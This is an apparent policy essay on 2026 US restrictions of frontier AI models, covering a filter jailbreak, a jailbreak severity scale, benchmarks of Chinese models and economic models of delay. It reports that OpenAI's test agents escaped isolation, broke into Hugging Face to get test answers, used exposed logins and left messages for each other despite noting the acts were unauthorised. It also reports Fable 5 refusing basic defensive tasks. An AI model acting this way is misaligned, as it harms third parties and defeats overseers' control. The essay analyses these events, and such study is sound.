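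Anthropic was not a neutral tester, because it wanted its product back on sale. It chose which models to try and how to prompt them, and it reported which models succeeded but not how many attempts each one needed. Testers who already know the answers may also steer a weak model towards them without meaning to. But Amazon and the NSA had the original findings and could run the same public models, so they could easily have exposed a false claim. About two weeks before Anthropic published its results, the experts who signed the open letter had also said that GPT-5.5, Kimi and two Claude models could do the same things.

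Anthropic's test was also limited because it repeated what Amazon's researchers did and didn't explore what someone else might have done with their technique. An official who had just learned of a working bypass could reasonably wonder what a more determined person would get from it. Anthropic answered that the technique reached only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless.

That answer is convincing for the flaws but less so for the exploit. In early July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's filters are meant to stop. It classifies finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, and developing exploits as a high-risk activity that the company intends to block. By that list, Fable 5 probably should have refused the demonstration. Moussouris sees it as ordinary defensive work, because a defender who has fixed a flaw needs code that checks whether the fix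 holds. The same code can be used for attack or defense, and a filter has to allow or block it without information about who is asking.

The new filter stops Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but someone who keeps trying might still get through. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts would not be independent, and monitoring might catch a user after dozens of blocked attempts. Anthropic also says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. However, the 99 percent figure applies to only one known technique, so it can't be used to predict how well the filter would stop a new one.

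Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless requests the new filter refuses. Even a small increase would matter, because honest users vastly outnumber attackers. If the filter wrongly stopped another 1% of harmless requests, another 10,000 out of every million would go to the weaker Opus 4.8. CyberScoop reported that security workers were already joking on launch day about basic defensive tasks that Fable 5 would not do.

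The public knows of CAISI's favourable verdict on the safeguards only through Anthropic, and CAISI's own position was insecure. Representative Khanna (2026) complained to Lutnick in August that it had no permanent leadership after its previous head lasted four days in April.

### Scoring the jailbreak

Anthropic's proposed severity scale is another way to judge the finding. Mitchell (2026) reported on the draft on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

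The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, then adds up the scores. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to weaponize it is.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

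Amazon's finding rates CJS-0 on the scale if Anthropic's replication is correct. If an official disputed that rating and credited the jailbreak with a small capability gain, the total score would probably still be low. The jailbreak's breadth would raise the score somewhat, since it worked on several flaws, but it would score low on ease of weaponization because the researchers had to work through several steps by hand. Discoverability is harder to judge. Amazon reported the technique privately, which lowers the score, but its researchers found it in only a couple of days, so others might have found it too.

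The total score is only a minimum. An assessor can raise the final level if the criteria seem to understate the real risk, but the draft does not settle who makes that judgement. On 12 June, Bessent could have accepted all of Anthropic's scores and still called the jailbreak serious.

The capability rule is also a poor guide to the total danger. If five public models can each help an attacker in the same way, a jailbreak of any one of them scores zero, even though attackers are better off than they would be if all five were secure. The added risk is the right measure for deciding whether to take one company's product off the market, since the attacker would just use another model. But a Treasury official trying to protect banks also needs to know the total. The company that drafted the scale is also the one whose jailbreak would score lowest on it, although other companies were helping to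 revise it.

### Whether Chinese models had caught up

Restricting an American model achieves little if attackers can download an equally good one from elsewhere. On 29 June, an Axios article on the split among Trump's allies cited two evaluations as showing that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. Axios had named the evaluations four days earlier in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They came from the security companies Semgrep and Graphistry, and the model that did so well was GLM-5.2. The Beijing company Z.ai released it with open weights on 16 June, so it was not yet available to download when Lutnick sent his letter on 12 June.

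In *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), Semgrep asked each model to find missing permission checks in real open-source applications, then calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of reported flaws that were real with the share of real flaws that the model found. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent with little more than a prompt, and two versions of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, scored 37 and 28 percent. The software around each model made a bigger difference. GPT-5.5 scored 20 percent in one configuration and 61 percent inside Semgrep's own product, which first finds the relevant parts of the code and directs the model to them.

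Semgrep warned that this was "one task, one dataset, one run", and the caution was justified. In a new comparison it published in August, GLM-5.2 scored 27 percent on the same kind of flaw.

eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of Graphistry's 59 challenges in investigating security incidents. This was the most of any open-weight model and matched some setups that used closed models. Claude Opus solved 35 when it ran inside Graphistry's own software.

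Neither company tested Mythos or measured how well the models write exploits. Their tests support the claim that a cheap Chinese model was good at certain defensive jobs, but three later evaluations of offensive skill put it clearly behind the frontier. CAISI found that its cyber abilities matched those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) placed it in a similar range but found that it had trouble staying on track in long attacks, often completing the early stages but never finishing one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

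| Test | GLM-5.2 | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, June: finding missing permission checks (F1) | 39% | Claude Code 37% and 28%; GPT-5.5 20% |
| Graphistry: 59 incident investigations | 28 solved | Claude Opus with Graphistry's software, 35 solved |
| CAISI: building browser exploits | 21.4% | Mythos Preview 57.2%; GPT-5.5 40.7%; Opus 4.8 38.1% |
| CAISI: difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3% | GPT-5.5 70.5%; Mythos Preview 65.6%; Opus 4.8 48.4% |
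| Irregular: long attack scenarios | None solved | Mythos 5 36.7%; Opus 4.8 16.6% (Anthropic's figures) |

CAISI's finding that American models were still worth controlling suited the department it belongs to, which had issued the June order. But AISI and Irregular reached much the same conclusion with different tests.

If open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, one comparable to Mythos Preview, which had a limited release in April, would appear between August and November. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would reproduce that spring's unusually large jumps. If they do, restricting a closed model gives defenders a few months at most before attackers have a comparable model with no filters to get past. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the exploit-writing tasks in CAISI's safeguard tests, and anyone who runs an open model can remove whatever refusals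 it has. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, appeared in mid-August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the Chinese company considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Washington had not ordered the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws.

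That comparison proves little, because Epoch AI had decided in June that CyberGym was essentially saturated, meaning the best models already scored about as high as the test allows. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* put the new model level with Opus 4.8 at finding flaws, but behind the newest American models. Saturation is a problem for regulators too. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a Stanford report's warning that tests meant to stay difficult for years "are saturated in months". If the NSA sets its classified threshold on such a test, it will soon be unable to tell an exceptional model from an ordinary one.

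### The break-in at Hugging Face

Benchmarks measure what a model can do in a laboratory, and there was little sign of disaster outside the laboratory in June. Criminals on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, but a consultant who follows them told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits in circulation "just aren't that good right now".

In the most serious known incident of the summer, OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during the company's own tests, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability in a system it believed was isolated, and had turned off its usual filters to see their full strength. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.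 According to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026), a Chinese open model helped in its defence.

The incident supports the officials' general fear. AI agents broke into a real company's systems by finding and combining several previously unknown flaws, so the skills seen in benchmarks were useful in practice. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) concluded that models can carry out complex attacks, particularly when their safeguards are off. That makes a universal jailbreak of a frontier model look more dangerous than it did in June. The incident also undermines the idea that Anthropic's models were a special case, since one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public on 9 July.

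But this danger differed from the one Lutnick's letter described. OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company while working on a legitimate task, because the attack looked like a way to complete it. No foreign spy or criminal had jailbroken them. Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was probably unauthorised, but they continued anyway.

OpenAI's later disclosures made the episode look less like a single accident. A week after the first announcement, the company reported that its models had also used exposed login details to get into a few accounts on other services, in some cases during other tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, traced the trouble to May, when agents in training that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another. One team noticed some of this late that month,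 but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand its significance, and the tests resumed. The company called the affair a "warning shot".

### Whether a release review would have helped

A review before release would probably not have prevented the break-in, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The model was not going to trusted partners either, so OpenAI had no obvious reason to submit it voluntarily under the June order.

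Release reviews can miss dangers from models that a company uses only internally. On 26 June, OpenAI began the restricted preview of GPT-5.6 that officials had asked for. On the same day, according to OpenAI's August account, agents gained administrator rights over an internal company service. Officials spent the next week and a half examining GPT-5.6, while the more urgent problem was in models inside OpenAI that customers would never see.

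GPT-5.6 Sol did go through review and still took part in the break-in, though in a smaller role. CAISI's testers did not necessarily make a mistake, because they had to judge whether the model was safe for customers to use with its filters on, and OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to examine how OpenAI contained and monitored its own experiments.

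More reviews could add to this kind of risk if developers prepare for them by running more hacking tests with the safeguards off. Such tests are necessary because nobody can set a sensible threshold for dangerous models without knowing what the models can do. But the tests may cause the harm they are meant to measure if the developer can't contain the model.

A release review is better suited to catching misuse by customers, but it has limits there too. Officials had tested Fable 5 before its launch, yet Amazon's researchers got around its safeguards within about two days. A longer review might have found their technique first, or found others and missed that one.

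After the break-in, OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly, limited their internet access and spent more computing power on monitoring its agents' reasoning. These measures had little to do with release. In July OpenAI admitted that they came "at the cost of research velocity", and it also delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI's own failure to contain its models had slowed its AI development.

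## What the restrictions did to AI progress: the measurements

The dates when customers lost a model and got it back are public, so it is fairly easy to calculate how long the government's restrictions denied them access. It is harder to establish whether the restrictions slowed progress. That depends on how often better models came out and how fast the best models improved.

### Days of lost access

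The table covers the known cases in 2026 in which the government delayed access to a model, or may have done so.

| Model | Government action | Who waited | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Opposed wider access in May | Organisations hoping to join Project Glasswing | Unknown, at most about a month |
| Fable 5 | Export control order, 12 June | Everyone, until 1 July | About 19 |
| Mythos 5 | The same order | Approved US organisations, until 26 June | 14 |
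| Mythos 5 | The same order | Other trusted users, including foreign ones | At least 18 |
| GPT-5.6 | Request for a limited preview | Everyone except about 20 partners, 26 June to 9 July | 13, less any testing OpenAI would have done anyway, plus any wait before the preview |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Early access for officials | Unknown | Undisclosed |
| Models since the August framework | Voluntary review, if it took place | Unknown | Undisclosed |

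The delays to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 overlapped by five days. For the 27 days from 12 June to 9 July, the public lacked access to at least one new frontier model that other people had already used.

The loss to users also depends on which other models they could use. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI's progress, Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score is useful only for comparing models. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year.

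Fable 5 scored 162.5. The best model still on sale after the shutdown was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7. The difference of 0.8 points is about 20 days of progress at the usual rate, so the order set the public frontier back by roughly three weeks, and the setback lasted about as long. Customers who stayed with Anthropic lost more, because they fell back on Opus 4.8, which scored 157.7, about four months behind Fable 5. All these scores are uncertain by a few points. For example, the 90 percent interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

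GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, slightly less than GPT-5.5 Pro, so delaying it did not delay a new record. The delay did keep a better model from people who used the ordinary GPT-5.5, which scored 158.7.

### How often better models came out

Between September 2024 and 9 June 2026, a new model took Epoch AI's record 12 times, or once every 53 days on average. In the last year of that period, the average interval was about 46 days.

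Fable 5's record stood for longer. No model on Epoch AI's list beat it in the 65 days to 13 August, the date of the latest release in the data. That is the longest wait since early 2025, when 104 days passed between OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A critic could reasonably call this the first sign of a slowdown.

But the government's delays probably did not cause it. GPT-5.6 Sol did not set a record on 9 July, and it would not have set one on 26 June. The request to OpenAI could have mattered only if it stopped a Pro version of GPT-5.6. The Pro versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored two to three points above the ordinary ones, and a Pro version of GPT-5.6 with the same advantage would have beaten Fable 5. Epoch AI lists no such model, and nobody has reported that the government stopped one.

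Developers also kept releasing models at the same pace. Epoch AI's list has 20 models from the 65 days ending 9 June and 20 from the next 65 days. American companies made 10 of the first 20 and 14 of the second. Anthropic itself released Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Opus 5, which scored within a point of Fable 5, on 24 July.

Release dates are an imperfect guide to progress because a model exists for some time before its release. METR (2026) recorded observations of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and Anthropic released the model 47 days later, on 9 November. That wait was longer than either of the well-documented government delays. It is not publicly known how much of it, if any, officials caused.

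### How fast the best models improved

The record score was rising again by the autumn. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's September model a score of 166 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Extending the line Epoch AI fitted to the records up to June gives a best score of between 165 and 166 for September, so GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly on trend three months after the order.

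The record then jumped to 174 with Fable 5.2, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. The earlier trend predicted about 168 for early November, so the model was about five months ahead of it. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the record rose 11.5 points in 153 days, or about 27 points a year, nearly double the earlier rate. That calculation depends heavily on a single model, whose score lies at the upper edge of the range Epoch AI considered likely. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds models, so these scores can change by a few points.

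Evidence from inside Anthropic also suggests faster progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that METR examined the company for 11 weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to Globaia, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the index before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. That is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

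METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration appears to continue when the models Anthropic had not released are included. If so, anyone who judged progress only by the models on sale would have underestimated it.

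A less dramatic explanation comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same about a year later. If so, each company sped up once, from the same technique, and the industry is not accelerating repeatedly. Under either explanation, Anthropic's pace changed around October 2025, eight months before the order, so the order did not cause the change. It did not visibly end it either.

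METR's other main measure is the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that an AI agent has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR times people on a large set of software tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the time horizon's doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158.

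This measure became unreliable just when the restrictions began. The best models had reached about 17 hours by April, and METR warns that it cannot measure beyond 16 hours with those tasks. It published no horizon for several of the spring's models, including GPT-5.5. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new set of measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The models' judgement lagged behind, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

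Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that such benchmarks overstate what AI can do. He compares them with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, where at 80 percent reliability models handle tasks 33 to 41 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. The length of tasks that models could handle in OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted. The timing fits the critics' case, but Naam attributes the shortfall to real research being messier than a benchmark. He also compares the growth with forecasts, not with OpenAI's growth before June, so the comparison does not show whether growth slowed.

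Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. Their estimate runs only to mid-2026, and companies commit to buying chips long in advance, so it would hardly reflect any effect of the June order on investment yet.

The other is mathematics. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Those six months are almost exactly the period since the order. The October results came from a model the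 public could not use, so they are evidence of AI progress but not of public access to it.

### Why before and after are not enough

These measurements don't rule out that AI would have improved even faster without the restrictions. To show that it would have, critics would need to compare 2026 with the same year without the June order, which no one can observe. Other changes that year could have hidden a slowdown. AI took over more of the work of building AI, developers had more chips, and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

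The measures are also too coarse to detect the losses in question. If all AI progress worldwide had stopped for the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline, the index, which rises about 14 points a year, would have ended up 0.7 points lower. The uncertainty in Fable 5's own score is several times that. A new record on 12 November was predicted to be 168, and it would have fallen below Epoch AI's 90 percent range only if it had been under 164.5, a shortfall equal to about three months without any progress. The data are therefore evidence against the claim that the restrictions stopped or badly slowed AI, but they provide very little evidence about a loss of days or a couple of weeks.

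A formal test for a change in pace would not help much yet. Epoch AI's current trend for reasoning models is based on 13 record-setting models, and only a few have appeared since June, not enough to distinguish a change in the trend from ordinary scatter. When Epoch AI looked for an earlier change of pace, it checked four measures of capability in case one was misleading.

Comparing developers is better than comparing dates. Officials restricted Anthropic and OpenAI in June but are not known to have restricted other American companies' models. If the restrictions had seriously hurt development, the other companies should have gained ground, but they did not obviously do so. The best model that Google, xAI or Meta released by mid-August scored 157.1, more than five points behind Fable 5, and OpenAI and Anthropic set the autumn's known records. The weakness of this comparison is that officials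 picked the two companies because their models were the most capable, so those companies might have pulled further ahead without the restrictions.

### The arithmetic of delay

Since the data cannot detect a small effect, it helps to work out how large one could plausibly be. Let C(t) be the capability of the best model at time t, and suppose that it doubles every T days:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/T)

If the public gets every model d days late, what it has at time t is the frontier of d days earlier:

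A(t) = C(t − d) = C(t) × 2^(−d/T)

With a doubling time of four months (T = 120) and a constant delay of 30 days, the last factor is 2^(−¼), or 0.84, so available models are always 16 percent below the frontier. Because the factor does not depend on t, they improve as fast as the frontier does. When a permanent 30-day review begins, the public waits an extra 30 days once, and after that new models arrive as often as before.

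METR's estimate of 129 days changes the gap only slightly, to 15 percent. People would have a model with a time horizon of about 14.5 hours when the best model's was 17 hours. Across METR's interval of 104 to 158 days, the gap falls from 18 to 12 percent.

If progress has since sped up, a delay of the same length holds back more progress. Doubling the pace would shorten the doubling time for task lengths to about 65 days. This is only a rough guess, because METR's estimate for Anthropic uses index points rather than task lengths.

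| Delay applied to every release | Doubling in 120 days | In 129 days | In 65 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days (as with GPT-5.6) | 7% below the frontier | 7% | 13% |
| 30 days (the maximum review) | 16% | 15% | 27% |
| 60 days (a review, then 30 days with partners) | 29% | 28% | 47% |

The frontier itself has not slowed so far. It may slow if development depends partly on public use, because customers provide revenue and outside researchers find uses and faults. Suppose a fifth of progress depends on public use, and a 19-day shutdown removes that fifth. The frontier then advances at 80 percent of its normal speed for 19 days and ends up 3.8 days behind. With a doubling time of 129 days, the best model at any later date would be about 2 percent less capable than it would have been without the shutdown.

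The number of days lost does not depend on the doubling time, and it need not grow. If each model's capability determines how quickly developers reach the next, a developer that is four days late today will be four days late at every later stage, even if progress keeps accelerating. It may catch up a little because chip deliveries continue during a shutdown.

The one-fifth share is an assumption, because nobody has measured it. At 5 percent the loss would be one day, and at 50 percent it would be nine and a half days. The actual figure for June was probably lower than in the example, because only one model was missing and customers kept using and paying for others.

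If fear of another order lowered the rate of AI progress by 5 percent, the frontier would be 18 days behind after one year, 36 days behind after two, and further behind each year after that. This delay would soon outweigh the effect of the Fable 5 shutdown. The critics' strongest argument is therefore about how the order affects the later behavior of companies, investors and researchers.

### Competition and investment

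Aaron Levie, the chief executive of Box, told Axios in late June that a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging" between laboratories had helped drive AI's progress. If officials hold back the leading laboratory, the others have less reason to hurry. Levie is right about the leapfrogging. Globaia counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record has passed from one laboratory to another.

The lead kept changing after the June order. OpenAI took it from Anthropic with GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic took it back with Fable 5.2 in November. That is two changes in five months, compared with five in the 21 months before the order. The numbers are small, but they are evidence against the prediction.

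Some observers expected investors to react too. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" and predicted "re-rating pressure", meaning that investors would value AI companies less if the government could delay their best products. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Ground Level AI, in a remark quoted by Axios, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market." Chatham House also thought the unpredictability was bad for investors.

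There was no crash, and Anthropic, the company that officials had treated most harshly, went ahead with its record share sale in November. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, called the sale a blockbuster.

Kedrosky's milder prediction is harder to dismiss, since investors might have paid even more for a company without such risks. Testing it would require comparing what they paid per dollar of expected revenue before and after June, and revenue was changing quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the growth of frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. When sales grow that fast, a company's value can rise steeply even while investors discount it for political risk. Comparable revenue figures for the months after June would help, but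 Todd's series ends too early.

### Chinese models

Axios reported in the same article that use of Chinese open models had surged in recent weeks on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, and that they held several of its top places. Axios attributed the surge to companies' efforts to cut costs, although the timing suggests a connection with the restrictions. OpenRouter's customers are also a poor sample of all users, because they choose among models more freely than most.

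Later evidence also supports cost as the explanation. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees examined why American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash used Chinese models. According to The Record, the chairs said the models were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. The chairs were alarmed by the trend and had no obvious reason to play down any role the US government had in it, except to protect an administration of their own party.

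Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that companies consider open models they could own, or avoid the newest models altogether, because officials could withdraw an American model at a moment's notice. This reason to switch is unrelated to price. A company that downloads a model's weights has protection against an order like Lutnick's. The number of companies that took this advice is unknown.

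Constellation Research also predicted that American developers would become more cautious and so be "more likely to be eclipsed by Chinese models". Chinese models did gain ground on Epoch AI's index over the summer. The best Chinese model in early June, Qwen3.7-Max, trailed Fable 5 by nine points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, trailed by five. The lag behind the American frontier shrank from about 159 days to about 133.

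However, Kimi K3 appeared only five weeks after the order, so Moonshot must have done most of the work on it beforehand. A single strong release can also narrow the gap only temporarily, and in November Fable 5.2 raised the American record by about eight points. China has not yet overtaken the United States, and its shortage of chips makes doing so harder. Bogaart and colleagues estimate China's share of the computing power delivered since 2022 at about 10 percent, compared with 72 percent for the United States.

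### Foreign researchers

One experiment gives some idea of how much two weeks without the newest models could have slowed Anthropic's foreign staff. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

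If a researcher did only tasks like this, 14 days without Fable 5 would yield about as much work as eight days with it, a loss of six days. That estimate is probably too high for June, because Anthropic's staff could fall back on Opus 4.8, which is better than Opus 4.6, and because much of research is not writing code against a clear target. The experiment was also a pilot with one task. The loss for the whole company would be this figure multiplied by the share of research that the affected people do, which Anthropic has not disclosed. If that share were a third, the loss would be at most two days on these assumptions.

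Critics worry more about recruitment. A foreign scientist who could suddenly lose access to the tools they need for work might prefer a job in London or Beijing, and an employer might hesitate to hire someone whose access depends on a licence. Both predictions are plausible, and either effect could slow progress for years, but no public data yet link the order to resignations, refused offers or changes in hiring.

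### Defenders

The loss to people who protect computer systems does not depend on whether AI progress slowed. Project Glasswing's first partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in the 56 days to 2 June, or about 180 a day. If that work had stopped for the 14 days before Mythos 5 returned to approved American organisations, they would have found about 2,500 flaws two weeks later. The real number must be much smaller, because Mythos Preview, the model that found the reported flaws, apparently stayed available.

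Finding a vulnerability late does harm only if an attacker exploits it in the meantime. The October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that cyber incidents have stayed flat since Fable 5's release. A disaster during the weeks when defenders lacked Mythos 5 is therefore unlikely, although victims can take months to discover a break-in. The data weakens officials' case for the restrictions just as much, because Fable 5 had been back on public sale for three months by then.

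Similar restrictions could harm defenders more in future. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, working backwards from fixes that Firefox's developers had written but users had not yet received. Z.ai had not yet released the model in June, but attackers can now download it. If defenders lack their best tools for a fortnight, attackers have that time to exploit flaws that somebody has already found.

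## Economic models and evidence from other regulated industries

Users and defenders lose something when a good model is unavailable for a few weeks, even if the loss is too small to appear in measurements of progress. The critics' last claim is that this loss is greater than the harm the delay prevents. Nobody has measured both for the 2026 cases, but a simple rule shows which quantities matter, and economists have studied similar choices about drugs, mobile apps and AI.

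### A rule for a single release

Suppose a developer or an official can hold a model back for d days, at a cost of c in lost benefits per day. Let p be the chance that an immediate release leads to serious harm, L the size of the loss, and r the share of the risk that waiting removes, for example because engineers improve the filters or defenders patch their software. Waiting pays when

p × L × r > c × d.

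This is the same comparison as in the fourth link, with different letters. L is now the damage an incident would do, and p × r is how much the incident's probability falls.

If a model brings $100 million in benefits a day, holding it back for 30 days costs $3 billion. If an incident would cost $50 billion and waiting removes half the risk, waiting saves p × $25 billion on average, where p is the chance of the incident without the delay. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if p is above 12 percent.

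These figures are illustrative, and c is easy to overstate. It should include only what people lose by using the next-best model instead. If that loss is $50 million a day, the break-even chance falls to 6 percent.

The table keeps the original $100 million and $50 billion and varies the other two quantities. "Never" means the break-even chance would be above 100 percent.

| Share of risk removed by waiting | 13 days | 30 days | 60 days |
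|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.2% | 12% | 24% |
| 25% | 10.4% | 24% | 48% |
| 10% | 26% | 60% | Never |
| 5% | 52% | Never | Never |

Rival models lower r, the share of the risk that a wait removes. If half the attackers switch to an equally useful model from another company, a 30-day wait removes a quarter of the risk, and the break-even probability of harm doubles to 24 percent. If nine in ten switch, the wait is not justified even if harm is certain. Anthropic's replication of the Amazon findings suggests that r was close to zero for that jailbreak.

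But honest users can switch too. If nine in ten of them find an equally good substitute, c falls to $10 million a day and the break-even chance returns to 12 percent. Rival models therefore weaken the case for waiting only if they are better substitutes for attackers than for everyone else. That may be true of open-weight models, which attackers can run without filters.

A longer wait usually removes more risk, but with diminishing returns, so a delay can be justified and still last too long. Suppose the first 30 days of testing remove half the risk and the next 30 days remove half of what is left. The second month is then worthwhile only if p is above 24 percent. If p is 12 percent, a 30-day wait breaks even, while a 15-day wait removes about 29 percent of the risk and has a net benefit of roughly $260 million.

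The case for waiting is stronger before an open-weight release. A company that sells access over the internet can switch the model off after the first attack, which limits the damage. If switching it off reduced the loss from $50 billion to $10 billion, the break-even chance for a 30-day wait would be 60 percent for the hosted model and still 12 percent for the open one. The August framework, however, applied review to closed models and exempted open ones.

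### The value of being able to change course

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. A government can dam a preserved valley later but cannot restore one it has flooded. They showed that if the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, a positive expected return is not enough to justify building now, even if the government is indifferent to risk. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value.

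To apply this to AI, suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being safe, in which case it is worth $10 billion, and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. A month of testing would show which it is, but would cost $3 billion in lost benefits if the model is safe.

| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | +$10 billion | −$50 billion | +$4.0 billion |
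| Test for a month, publish only if safe | +$7 billion | $0 | +$6.3 billion |
| Sell access now, withdraw if dangerous | +$10 billion | −$5 billion | +$8.5 billion |

Publishing the weights now has a positive expected value, but waiting is worth $2.3 billion more. The hosted model should go on sale immediately, because the company can mostly reverse that release if it turns out to be a mistake.

Waiting helps only if the developer learns something from it. If the month of testing revealed nothing, the developer would release the model anyway and the expected value would fall to $1.3 billion. People who oppose delays often argue that companies discover a model's faults by releasing it to users. If that is the only way to discover them, waiting only reduces the expected value.

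*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both by using a technology and as time passes. In each period, the company decides how far to scale up the technology, and it cannot scale it back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator but takes more risk than society would want, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

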